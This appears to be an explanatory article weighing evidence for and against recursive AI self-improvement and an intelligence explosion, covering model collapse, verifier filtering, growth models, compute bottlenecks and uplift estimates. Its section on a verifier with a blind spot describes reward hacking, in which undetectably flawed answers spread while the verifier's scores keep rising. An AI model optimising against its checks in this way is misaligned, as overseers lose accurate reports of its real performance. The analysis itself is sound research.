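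A system can also work without people and still not be closed. An automated laboratory, for example, could run experiments that show its predictions were wrong. The title of Zenil and colleagues' paper states that self-improvement is "not near" without symbolic model synthesis, but they define this term broadly enough to include any system that builds programs, equations or theories and tests them against evidence. Their argument, though strong against a model that only imitates itself, is therefore much weaker against an AI system that does research.

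### Model collapse

Training on generated data can make a model worse. When each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output, the models gradually reflect the original data less accurately. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this process *model collapse* in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare cases disappear first. If an expression occurs in one of every 1,000 sentences, a sample of 1,000 sentences has about a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained on a sample without the expression is unlikely to pass it on to the next model. Errors also accumulate when a model is too simple to represent the data accurately, or when its training method fits the data imperfectly.

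Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model further on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later generation on text that its predecessor had written. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, while the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers included a random 10% of the original data in each round of training, performance declined only slightly.

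In practice, developers can keep their old data as they add new data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with replacing the data in every generation. Small language models trained on children's stories got steadily worse when new stories replaced the old ones, but their error stayed the same or fell when the old stories were kept alongside the new.

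They also analysed a simple mathematical case, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The table shows how many times larger the error is than in the first generation:

| Training data | Error after *n* generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | *n* | 100 |
| Only the latest output, but more of it each time | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* | 5.2 |
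| The original data and all later output | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/*n*² | 1.6 |

In the last case, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial value, however many generations follow. This avoids collapse, but the first model is still the best one. The result also doesn't always hold. Image models in the same study slowly got worse even when the researchers kept all the data.

Zenil and colleagues use another simple model to show how much outside data is needed. If a fraction *α* of each new model comes from the real data and the rest from the old model, the difference between the model and reality is multiplied by 1 − *α* each round. This difference can still approach zero if *α* does too, as long as *α* doesn't fall too fast. If *α* is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the difference after *n* rounds is 1/(*n* + 1) of its original size. If *α* is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, more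 than half of the original difference always remains.

Some systems also become stable without real data. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* found that successive learners in a mathematical model of language learning could settle on an orderly set of data. But stable data can still be inaccurate, and stability alone doesn't make a model better.

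### Generating answers and checking them

Developers usually filter a model's output before training the model on it. They can have the model produce many answers, use a verifier to discard the bad ones, and train on the rest. This can help even when the model is its own verifier, because checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this advantage as the *generation-verification gap*:

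gap = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all the answers

For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions and get 100 right. If a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, it accepts 90 right answers and 180 wrong ones. A third of the accepted answers are right, compared with 10% of all the answers, a gap of about 23 percentage points. If retraining makes the model's new answers match the accepted ones, its accuracy rises to 33%.

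Each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. From a starting ratio of 1:9, accuracy rises to 33%, then 69%, then 91%. It rises because the verifier uses knowledge that the model wasn't using when it answered, even though no new facts have entered the system.

Song and colleagues found that the size of the gap depended on the task. On trivia questions, the largest version of Qwen-2, an open language model, was right 41% of the time, but filtering changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. If a model doesn't know who won an election, it probably can't check the answer either. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%, while the smaller versions gained almost nothing. Checking a sudoku is much easier than solving one, but it still takes some reasoning ability.

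Repeating the process on school mathematics problems almost eliminated the gap within two or three rounds, for large and small models alike. The models became more likely to solve a problem when given a few attempts but less likely when given many, which suggests that their answers had become less varied. Once a model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, the verifier has no better answer to select.

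These models are old and much weaker than the best current ones. Song and colleagues found that models trained with more computation could remove a larger share of their errors by this method, so the gains may have grown. But they also found that a given verifier became less useful as the model producing the answers improved, because that model's mistakes were harder to spot. So the verifier has to improve as well.

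### A verifier with a blind spot

The calculation above assumes that the verifier rejects most wrong answers of every kind. Suppose instead that 1% of the initial answers contain a flaw that the verifier can't detect, so it always accepts them. As before, 10% of the initial answers are right, and the other 89% are ordinary mistakes.

| Rounds of retraining | Right | Undetectably flawed | Otherwise wrong | Share the verifier accepts |
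|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 89% | 28% |
| 3 | 81% | 11% | 8% | 86% |
| 5 | 85% | 14% | Below 1% | 91% |
| 10 | 78% | 22% | Almost none | 92% |
| 22 | 49.6% | 50.4% | Almost none | 95% |
| 44 | 9% | 91% | Almost none | 99% |

The flawed answers spread because the verifier accepts all of them but only 90% of the right ones. After *n* rounds, the number of flawed answers for each right answer is

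0.1 × (1/0.9)ⁿ

This passes 1 after about 22 rounds. Accuracy peaks at 85% after four or five rounds and then falls, while the share of answers the verifier accepts keeps rising. Somebody who saw only the verifier's scores would think the model was still improving. This kind of reward hacking can occur without any part of the system intending to cheat.

A second verifier, even an imperfect one, can prevent the flawed answers that the first one misses from becoming more common. If the first accepts 90% of right answers and all of these flawed ones, and the second accepts 90% of right answers and half of the flawed ones, then 81% of right answers and 50% of flawed ones pass both. Flawed answers therefore become rarer relative to right ones in every round. Song and colleagues found that different checking methods often disagreed and that combining them generally improved the results. The benefit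 depends on the second verifier not sharing the first one's blind spot, which is harder to ensure if both are the same model with different instructions.

Outside checks, such as a proof checker or an experiment, can find errors that a model misses when it judges its own work. But these checks can also fail, since software tests can miss a bug and a benchmark can reward the wrong kind of answer.

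### Chollet's argument from the environment

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that a mind can't become arbitrarily intelligent by redesigning itself. In outline, his argument was:

1. Intelligence is specialised for particular problems. Averaged over every possible problem, no method does better than random search.
2. A mind also needs a suitable body and environment. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long.
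3. Most human ability comes from civilisation, including language, books and tools, rather than from individual brains.
4. A better brain would therefore soon find that its surroundings limited what it could do.

Part of Chollet's evidence was that most people with exceptionally high IQ scores don't make exceptional discoveries. He also argued that science already improves its own tools and methods, yet this has not led to explosive progress, because further advances keep getting harder.

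Yudkowsky replied later that year in *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that average performance across every possible problem is irrelevant because the real world has regular patterns. Human brains didn't evolve for space travel, but people could still work on the Moon. He also argued that the brain matters as well as the environment, since putting a chimpanzee in a human society doesn't make it a scientist.

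Chollet's point about the environment is stronger than his point about specialisation. AlphaZero's method worked for three different games, and language models do a much wider range of tasks. But even a good learning method is limited by its environment, which is why Clune wanted AI to generate new environments.

It is less clear that dependence on civilisation would limit AI. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they start with much of the knowledge that Chollet said a lone brain would lack. Companies can also run many copies of a model, give them tools and let them share results. The models still need the outside world for discoveries that depend on experiments.

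### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputed the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until the machines are far more intelligent than people. He argued that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, which its supporters had not provided. He also pointed to physical constraints, and argued that bottlenecks and the increasing scarcity of ideas could slow progress even if no ceiling is near.

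He also points out that for decades computing power grew exponentially, while performance at tasks such as chess, Go and weather forecasting rose only at a roughly steady rate. If this pattern holds, AI would need exponential growth in computing power just to maintain steady growth in intelligence.

Ord's paper offers a reply, although he wasn't responding to Thorstad. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which a 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises steadily, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Nobody has shown which measure better represents intelligence. This weakens claims that intelligence is growing exponentially as much as it weakens Thorstad's argument.

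Ord also points out that growth can accelerate for a while and then level off. The acceleration still matters if the plateau is many times higher than the starting point. Thorstad's demand for evidence is most convincing against claims that growth will continue until machines are vastly more intelligent than people. It is less convincing against the claim that AI could speed up its own development for several years and end up moderately better than people at most research. That outcome would require much less growth and could still be very important.

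### What is the "self" that improves?

In the essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, where the sound gets louder but turns into noise. He argues that swarms of AI agents have a similar problem because they are copies with the same training and tend to converge on the same ideas, while continued improvement needs variety.

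He also warns against assuming that progress on tasks with automatic checks will carry over to the rest of research. He cites *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), in which agents worked on questions from unpublished papers by human researchers. The agents could build and run experiments, but they didn't use feedback well or recognise when an approach had failed. The study covered only two cases, so it shows a weakness of those agents rather than a permanent limit.

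The answer to Salvaggio's question determines which limits apply. If the "self" is a model that writes its own training data and judges its own answers, it can't learn new facts about the outside world, and its blind spots may spread. If the "self" is a whole laboratory, with instruments, proof checkers, users and other people, it can keep gaining information, but much of what improves the model then comes from outside it. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, similarly distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is an important input into its own production, from a stronger kind. AI that helps people build better AI can be recursive in the weak sense without taking control of the process.

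An autonomous laboratory could still test its ideas against the world, so removing the people wouldn't necessarily close the system. But somebody or something would have to decide what counts as a better successor. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain suggests that each AI might be asked to refine the definition of "better" for the next. He notes that after a few generations the systems could be very different from the first, and that this also shows how hard it would be to start such a process. The first designers might not regard the later versions as improvements.

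## Does each improvement make the next one easier or harder?

A self-improving system can slow down long before it reaches any ceiling. Better AI helps find the next improvement, but researchers usually make the easy improvements first, so the next one may be harder to find. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumed that the extra help would outweigh the extra difficulty. Economists compare the two with a model they first used to explain economic growth.

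### The growth model

The model comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Applied to AI, it is

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *R*^*λ* · *A*^(1 − *β*)

*A* is the level of the software, for example how much work it can do with a given amount of computing power, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast that level rises. *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. Two numbers decide what happens:

- ***λ*** measures how much extra research effort helps. If *λ* is 1, twice the effort makes progress twice as fast. If *λ* is 0.5, it makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.
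- ***β*** measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If *β* is 0, the same effort produces the same percentage gain every year. If *β* is 1, the percentage gain halves each time the software doubles.

With a fixed number of human researchers, any *β* above 0 makes percentage growth slow down. The dispute is about what happens when AI does all the research and the amount of compute stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The equation then gives

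growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Progress therefore accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*. Economists usually state this condition with a single number, the *returns to research*, *r* = *λ*/*β*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, a doubling of research effort leads to two doublings of software efficiency, which lead to two further doublings of research effort. If *r* is below 1, each round produces fewer doublings than the one before.

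Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and *λ* is 1:

| | *β* = 0.5 (*r* = 2) | *β* = 1 (*r* = 1) | *β* = 1.25 (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.71 times | The same | 1.19 times |
| First five doublings, in months | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2, 24 |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 40 months | 10 years | 25 years |

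Progress can't accelerate when *r* is below 1, but it can continue. Even in the last column, where progress slows, software improves a thousandfold in 25 years without any more people or computers.

How quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*, which *r* doesn't determine. If *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.25, *r* is still 2, but each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last instead of 0.71.

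### Why the software never becomes infinite

In the column where *r* is 2, the doubling times get shorter so quickly that their sum is finite:

12 + 8.5 + 6 + 4.2 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 41 months

Taken literally, the model implies infinitely many doublings, and so infinitely good software, in less than three and a half years. This result is an artefact of the equation, which sets no minimum time for a doubling. The twentieth doubling would take about 12 hours and the fortieth about 42 seconds. In that time, a person or an AI would have to think of an improvement, test it and build it into a working system.

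*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a leading model can currently take three months or more, and that researchers must solve some problems one after another. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the paper, which takes an intelligence explosion seriously but rejects the infinite result. It adds that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits, and that economists have tested these economic models against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than the growth in question.

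Progress could be very fast even if it never became infinite. If no doubling could take less than a month, software in the *r* = 2 example would double faster and faster for the first eight doublings and then double every month. That is exponential growth of about 4,000-fold a year. The important questions are therefore whether *r* is above 1 when AI takes over the research, and how long it stays above 1.

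### Ideas getting harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues measured how quickly research gets harder. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By 2014, keeping this pace took about 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. They also found that research had become less productive in crops, medicine and the US economy as a whole.

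This work mainly shows that *β* is above 0, though people often cite it as evidence against an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires *β* to be below *λ*, which is possible even if ideas are getting harder to find. For chips, effort increased 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. That implies an *r* of about 5, far above the threshold. For the whole US economy, the figures imply an *r* of about one-third.

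Neither value can be applied directly to AI. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom's measure of effort is based on spending, which pays for equipment as well as researchers. In a loop driven by software alone, research labour grows but the stock of computers doesn't, so the relevant *r* is lower.

### Estimates of *r* for AI

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argued that *r* could plausibly be above 1, in which case progress in AI software might keep accelerating once AI did all the research, even without more hardware.

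Later that year, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for three areas of AI research in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, published by Epoch AI. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval rules out a loop that fades. If *λ* is 1 and *r* is 0.38, each doubling takes about three times as long as the one before.

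Using the central estimates averaged over the three areas, with *λ* at 1.40 and *β* at 1.01, Chan and colleagues calculated that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent doubling time for training efficiency, progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months. This assumes that *r* stays the same and that nothing else, such as a shortage of compute, holds research back.

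A *λ* of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, when adding researchers usually brings a less than proportional gain. The figure may be high because something else that contributed to the results was growing along with the number of researchers. Setting *λ* to 1 while keeping the same *r* would lengthen the 17 months to about 23, so it changes the speed more than the conclusion.

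The estimates of *r* may be too high for a world in which compute stays fixed. The number of researchers and the amount of compute rose together, so a calculation that credits all software progress to researchers may include gains that were possible only because of more compute. For example, the transformer brings large benefits in large training runs but relatively small ones in small runs.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme illustration. Let *T* be training compute, and suppose a model's capability is

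*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Better algorithms would then not help until somebody bought more computers. Real algorithms probably don't depend on scale this strongly, but an estimate made while compute was growing quickly could easily miss a weaker version of the effect.

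The measure of research effort is also crude. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each area. If this number grew tenfold while the real effort, including work in neighbouring fields, grew a hundredfold, the true *r* would be half the estimate. The estimate could equally be too low, if the number of people publishing grew faster than the real effort.

Some omissions in the estimates suggest that the true *r* is higher. Most estimates cover only a model's initial training, not later training or better scaffolds. They also measure how much the cost of training a model has fallen, but the number of AI systems a company can use as researchers depends more directly on the cost of running them. The historical data make an *r* above 1 plausible, but they are too weak to establish it.

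### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking. If a laboratory had a million times as many AI researchers but no more computers, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company minimising its costs will use about *σ*% more compute per worker. A high *σ* means that compute and labour can easily replace each other. If *σ* is 0, research needs them in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels.

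If labour *L* and compute *K* have equal weights, research output is

*F* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

If *σ* is 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and the formula becomes

*F* = 2 / (1/*K* + 1/*L*)

With *K* and *L* both at 1, output is 1. If labour becomes unlimited, 1/*L* falls to zero and output rises to 2. Unlimited AI labour would therefore only double research output. The table shows how much output rises when compute stays fixed:

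| Increase in AI labour | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The choice of *σ* matters little when AI doubles the amount of labour, but a great deal when AI multiplies it by 100. Data from a period when AI did little of the research may therefore be a poor guide to what happens after full automation.

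Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years, and they measured how much the companies increased their compute per employee in response. Their estimate, an elasticity of 2.58, implies that labour can replace compute fairly easily, so compute would not stop an intelligence explosion.

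Their other method gave the opposite answer. Useful experiments may have to grow as the best models do, so Whitfill and Wu replaced the amount of research compute with the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the best models. Although computing got cheaper, each of these experiments got more expensive. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

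More efficient software doesn't solve this problem by itself. If an algorithm halves the compute needed for an experiment, it also lets the company train a model that is effectively twice as big, so near-frontier experiments grow too and need as much compute as before. Learning more from small experiments could help. If a company could reliably predict a large model's behaviour from one a thousandth of the size, it could run a thousand experiments with the compute now needed for one. But AI would have to keep getting better at such predictions for this to sustain self-improvement.

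Neither estimate is reliable. The data consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu had only a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues report a later estimate by Epoch AI that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs 10%. The second estimate is especially vulnerable to errors in the ratio of research to training compute, because the number of near-frontier experiments depends directly on it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the ratio changed a lot over time, that estimate "could be badly wrong".

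Their theoretical result is more useful. If *σ* is above 1, an explosion still requires *λ* to exceed *β*. If *σ* is exactly 1, labour's share of *λ* must exceed *β*. With equal weights, growth in the earlier example, where *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0.5, would then be steady rather than accelerating. If *σ* is below 1, an explosion requires *β* to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

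If *σ* is below 1, the compute bottleneck eventually stops the acceleration, but AI research can first become many times faster than it is now. With a *σ* of 0.9, for example, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises research output about 16-fold, and no amount of extra AI labour can raise it more than 512-fold.

### Tasks that only people can do

Human work can be a bottleneck in the same way, as in Amdahl's law. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software that the basic model combines. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, while greater capability lets AI do tasks that previously only people could do.

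Extra copies of an AI can speed up research only so much if people must still do some of the tasks. If people must do a tenth of the work, extra copies can't make research more than ten times as fast. If a more capable model halves the human share, the limit rises to 20 times. So a loop that produces only cheaper copies of the same AI would soon stall, while one that also takes over the remaining human tasks could continue.

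Chan and colleagues report a theoretical result by Davidson and others that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could cause explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow the work. METR has looked for these bottlenecks inside AI companies, but its findings concern research that people still direct.

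### More researchers or better ones?

In the model so far, improving AI is equivalent to adding researchers. But many mediocre researchers may never do what one exceptional researcher could. If intelligence matters more than numbers, *r* may understate the strength of the loop. Philosophers and economists were debating this before there were useful data on AI research.

The philosopher David Chalmers made a careful case for an explosion in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). In simplified form:

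1. At some point, people will build AI that is more intelligent than they are.
2. This AI will be better than people at designing AI, so it can design something more intelligent than anything people could design.
3. An increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.
4. Each generation can therefore improve on the last by at least the same proportion.
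5. After enough generations, AI will be far more intelligent than people, unless something prevents it.

The third step, which Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, is the assumption missing from Good's argument. If every generation is 10% better than the last, the 25th successor is more than ten times as good as the original. But the argument fails if the gains shrink quickly enough.

Chalmers thought that a 10% increase in intelligence might well lead to a gain of more than 10% in the next generation. He pointed out that a fairly small difference in ability seemed to be why Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing important. The example is suggestive but hard to generalise from, because Turing also had training, colleagues and several centuries of mathematics, and nobody knows how to measure a 10% difference in intelligence. Chalmers himself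 listed diminishing returns among the obstacles that could make his thesis false.

In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argued that evolution from the ancestors of apes to people showed no sign of sharply diminishing returns to better brains. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and it evolved in a few million years, compared with hundreds of millions of years of earlier brain evolution. Yet people can do science and chimpanzees can't. If each gain in intelligence had required vastly more evolutionary work than the last, human intelligence should have taken much longer to evolve.

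He also questioned whether the history of technology was relevant. Over the past century the number of scientists grew, but their brains stayed the same. That history can show what happens when more people of the same ability work on harder problems, but not what happens when the researchers become more intelligent. The same objection applies to using Bloom's figures to predict the effects of AI.

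The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008, argued instead that "intelligence" is a name for many separate abilities, and that systems improve mainly through many small innovations, each useful for a few tasks. If so, a single insight into the design of minds is unlikely to improve everything at once. Hanson also thought that people had overtaken other apes largely because they could share what they learned, and Chollet later made a similar argument about civilisation. On this view, the rise of humans is evidence about the value of accumulated knowledge as much as about that of a better brain.

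Hanson concluded that no small group with a self-improving machine was likely to outgrow the rest of the world. It would have to produce more innovations than everybody else combined, and it could do better by trading with them. But he did not expect growth to be slow. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he pointed out that the world economy had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry. A third change of similar size would cut its doubling time to between a week and a month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else on its own.

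Modern AI gives each of them some support. A single training method has produced models that improve at programming, mathematics and many other tasks at once, which fits poorly with Hanson's picture of separate abilities. But these models learned from a huge amount of shared human knowledge, and several companies have built models of similar ability, as Hanson would have expected. This evidence doesn't settle whether a more intelligent model will find it easier to build its successor. To answer that, researchers need to measure how much research improves when it is done with better models.

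### A measurement of the loop

In their September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, asked whether AI progress had reached *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress with no growth in the number of people, the amount of compute or other outside inputs. They asked this instead of choosing among the competing definitions of recursive self-improvement.

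Their method treats AI development as a chain of causes. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. For each link, they asked by what percentage the output rises when the input rises by 1%, a number that economists call an *elasticity*. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives its overall strength:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

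The loop keeps accelerating on its own if the product is more than 1. An advantage of this method is that researchers can use it without understanding exactly how intelligence contributes to research, as long as they can measure how much research speeds up when the models improve.

They used these values:

- **Return to research: about 1.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled every year.
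- **Effect of efficiency on capability: about 6.5.** Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with Epoch's capabilities index, the ECI. On this scale, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
- **Effect of capability on research effort: unknown.** They worked out how large it would have to be.

Each improvement leads to another of the same size if research productivity rises by about 15% (1/6.5) for every ECI point. A 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points. At 15% per point, that makes research 1% more productive, which eventually produces another 1% gain in efficiency. If productivity rises by less than 15% per point, each gain is smaller than the last.

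They then estimated the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers had more recently reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the benefit at the start was close to zero, this works out at

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9% a point. By this calculation, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, research would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

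A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. In the model, if people or new computers improve AI by 1%, a loop with a strength of 0.6 adds another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. But progress would still depend on continued growth in these outside inputs.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it is the engineers' own estimate. It also concerns the work people do, which is only part of research. On the other hand, they mention an estimate that algorithmic efficiency is improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7% a point, so the same 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again.

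The effect of each new point has probably increased too. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could barely help them. An average since February 2025 may therefore understate the effect of the latest improvements. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

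### Acceleration in only some kinds of work

Even a loop that passes the threshold might stall or affect only part of AI development. If AI is good at improving only some of the algorithms, the others will eventually hold progress back. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Some improvements also have low limits. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

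Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help pick apples but can reach only the low branches. A new agent may quickly make many improvements that people had left undone, then make few more until a better agent arrives. This would explain a burst of progress such as the one in Karpathy's autoresearch experiment without implying that it will continue.

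Acceleration might also be limited to tasks whose results can be checked automatically. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" capabilities needed to improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could become extremely good at speeding up training and still improve slowly at work where success is harder to measure. However, a narrow system might discover something widely useful, such as an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples.

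Revenue creates another loop. Better models earn more money, which pays for more computers and data to build still better ones. This could relieve the compute bottleneck, and Cunningham and colleagues show that it makes self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach. But this loop is slower than the software loop, because companies have to build data centres and find customers.

### Naam's objection

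In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve very quickly and eventually to do research without people, but he doubts that this would produce runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough.

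His estimate is much more pessimistic than the economics paper's figures of 9% and 15%, which imply that the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Much of such a gap can come from the productivity figure. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, not four times. With those numbers, the same formula gives about 2% to 4% a point, so the loop would have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger. The two sides may therefore disagree more about how much AI currently helps than about the model.

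Naam also used OpenAI's records of its own research. OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. Based on general benchmark scores, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about four hours. He acknowledged that the two sets of tasks are different, but the 16-fold gap in task length suggests that benchmarks exaggerate how well AI does research on its own. An agent that has to complete hundreds of such steps in a row would often fail without a person to correct it.

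These records are good evidence that AI research was far from fully automated in the summer of 2026. They are weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation, because the *r* in the growth model describes a laboratory where AI does all the work. The feedback loop can be weak while people do the hardest tenth of the research and become much stronger once AI takes over that tenth. Naam's argument against an explosion after full automation relies on diminishing returns, so it depends on the same uncertain estimates of *r* as everyone else's.

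The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support him. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but, as with computer chips, rising difficulty doesn't by itself put *r* below 1.

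The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the other side in the same article. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly became very good, where great persistence uncovers many results that people had missed. In both his view and the apple-picking model, AI will find many easy improvements. The two differ over how many there are and whether making them will enable AI to make the rest.

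Naam's remaining argument was that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives a reason to be cautious about evidence of acceleration or its absence. A loop can become strong enough to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible, and rapid progress can come from outside inputs such as new computers. In the example at the start of this section, the first doubling of software takes 12 months whether *r* is 2 or 0.8. The next takes 8.5 months if *r* is 2 and 14.3 months if it is 0.8. Researchers could easily miss that difference if their measurements were noisy or the supply of compute was changing.

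## How much is AI speeding up its own development today?

To calculate the strength of the self-improvement loop, economists need to know the *uplift*, which is how many times faster or more productive research becomes with AI. They have had to rely on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. Uplift is usually largest for a single task. A programmer who writes code eight times faster doesn't become eight times as productive, since she also has to choose experiments and interpret results. Her company gains even less if she has to wait for computers to run the experiments. Uplift also doesn't distinguish between AI assisting people and AI doing research by itself, and AI could assist people a lot while being a poor independent researcher.

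### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most chose Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to speed them up by 24%, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?"). The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had made them 20% faster.

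The slowdown is not good evidence of AI's effect today, because coding agents have since improved enormously and the programmers in the trial knew their projects unusually well. According to Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, the organization could not easily repeat the trial because programmers had become too unwilling to work without AI. But the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

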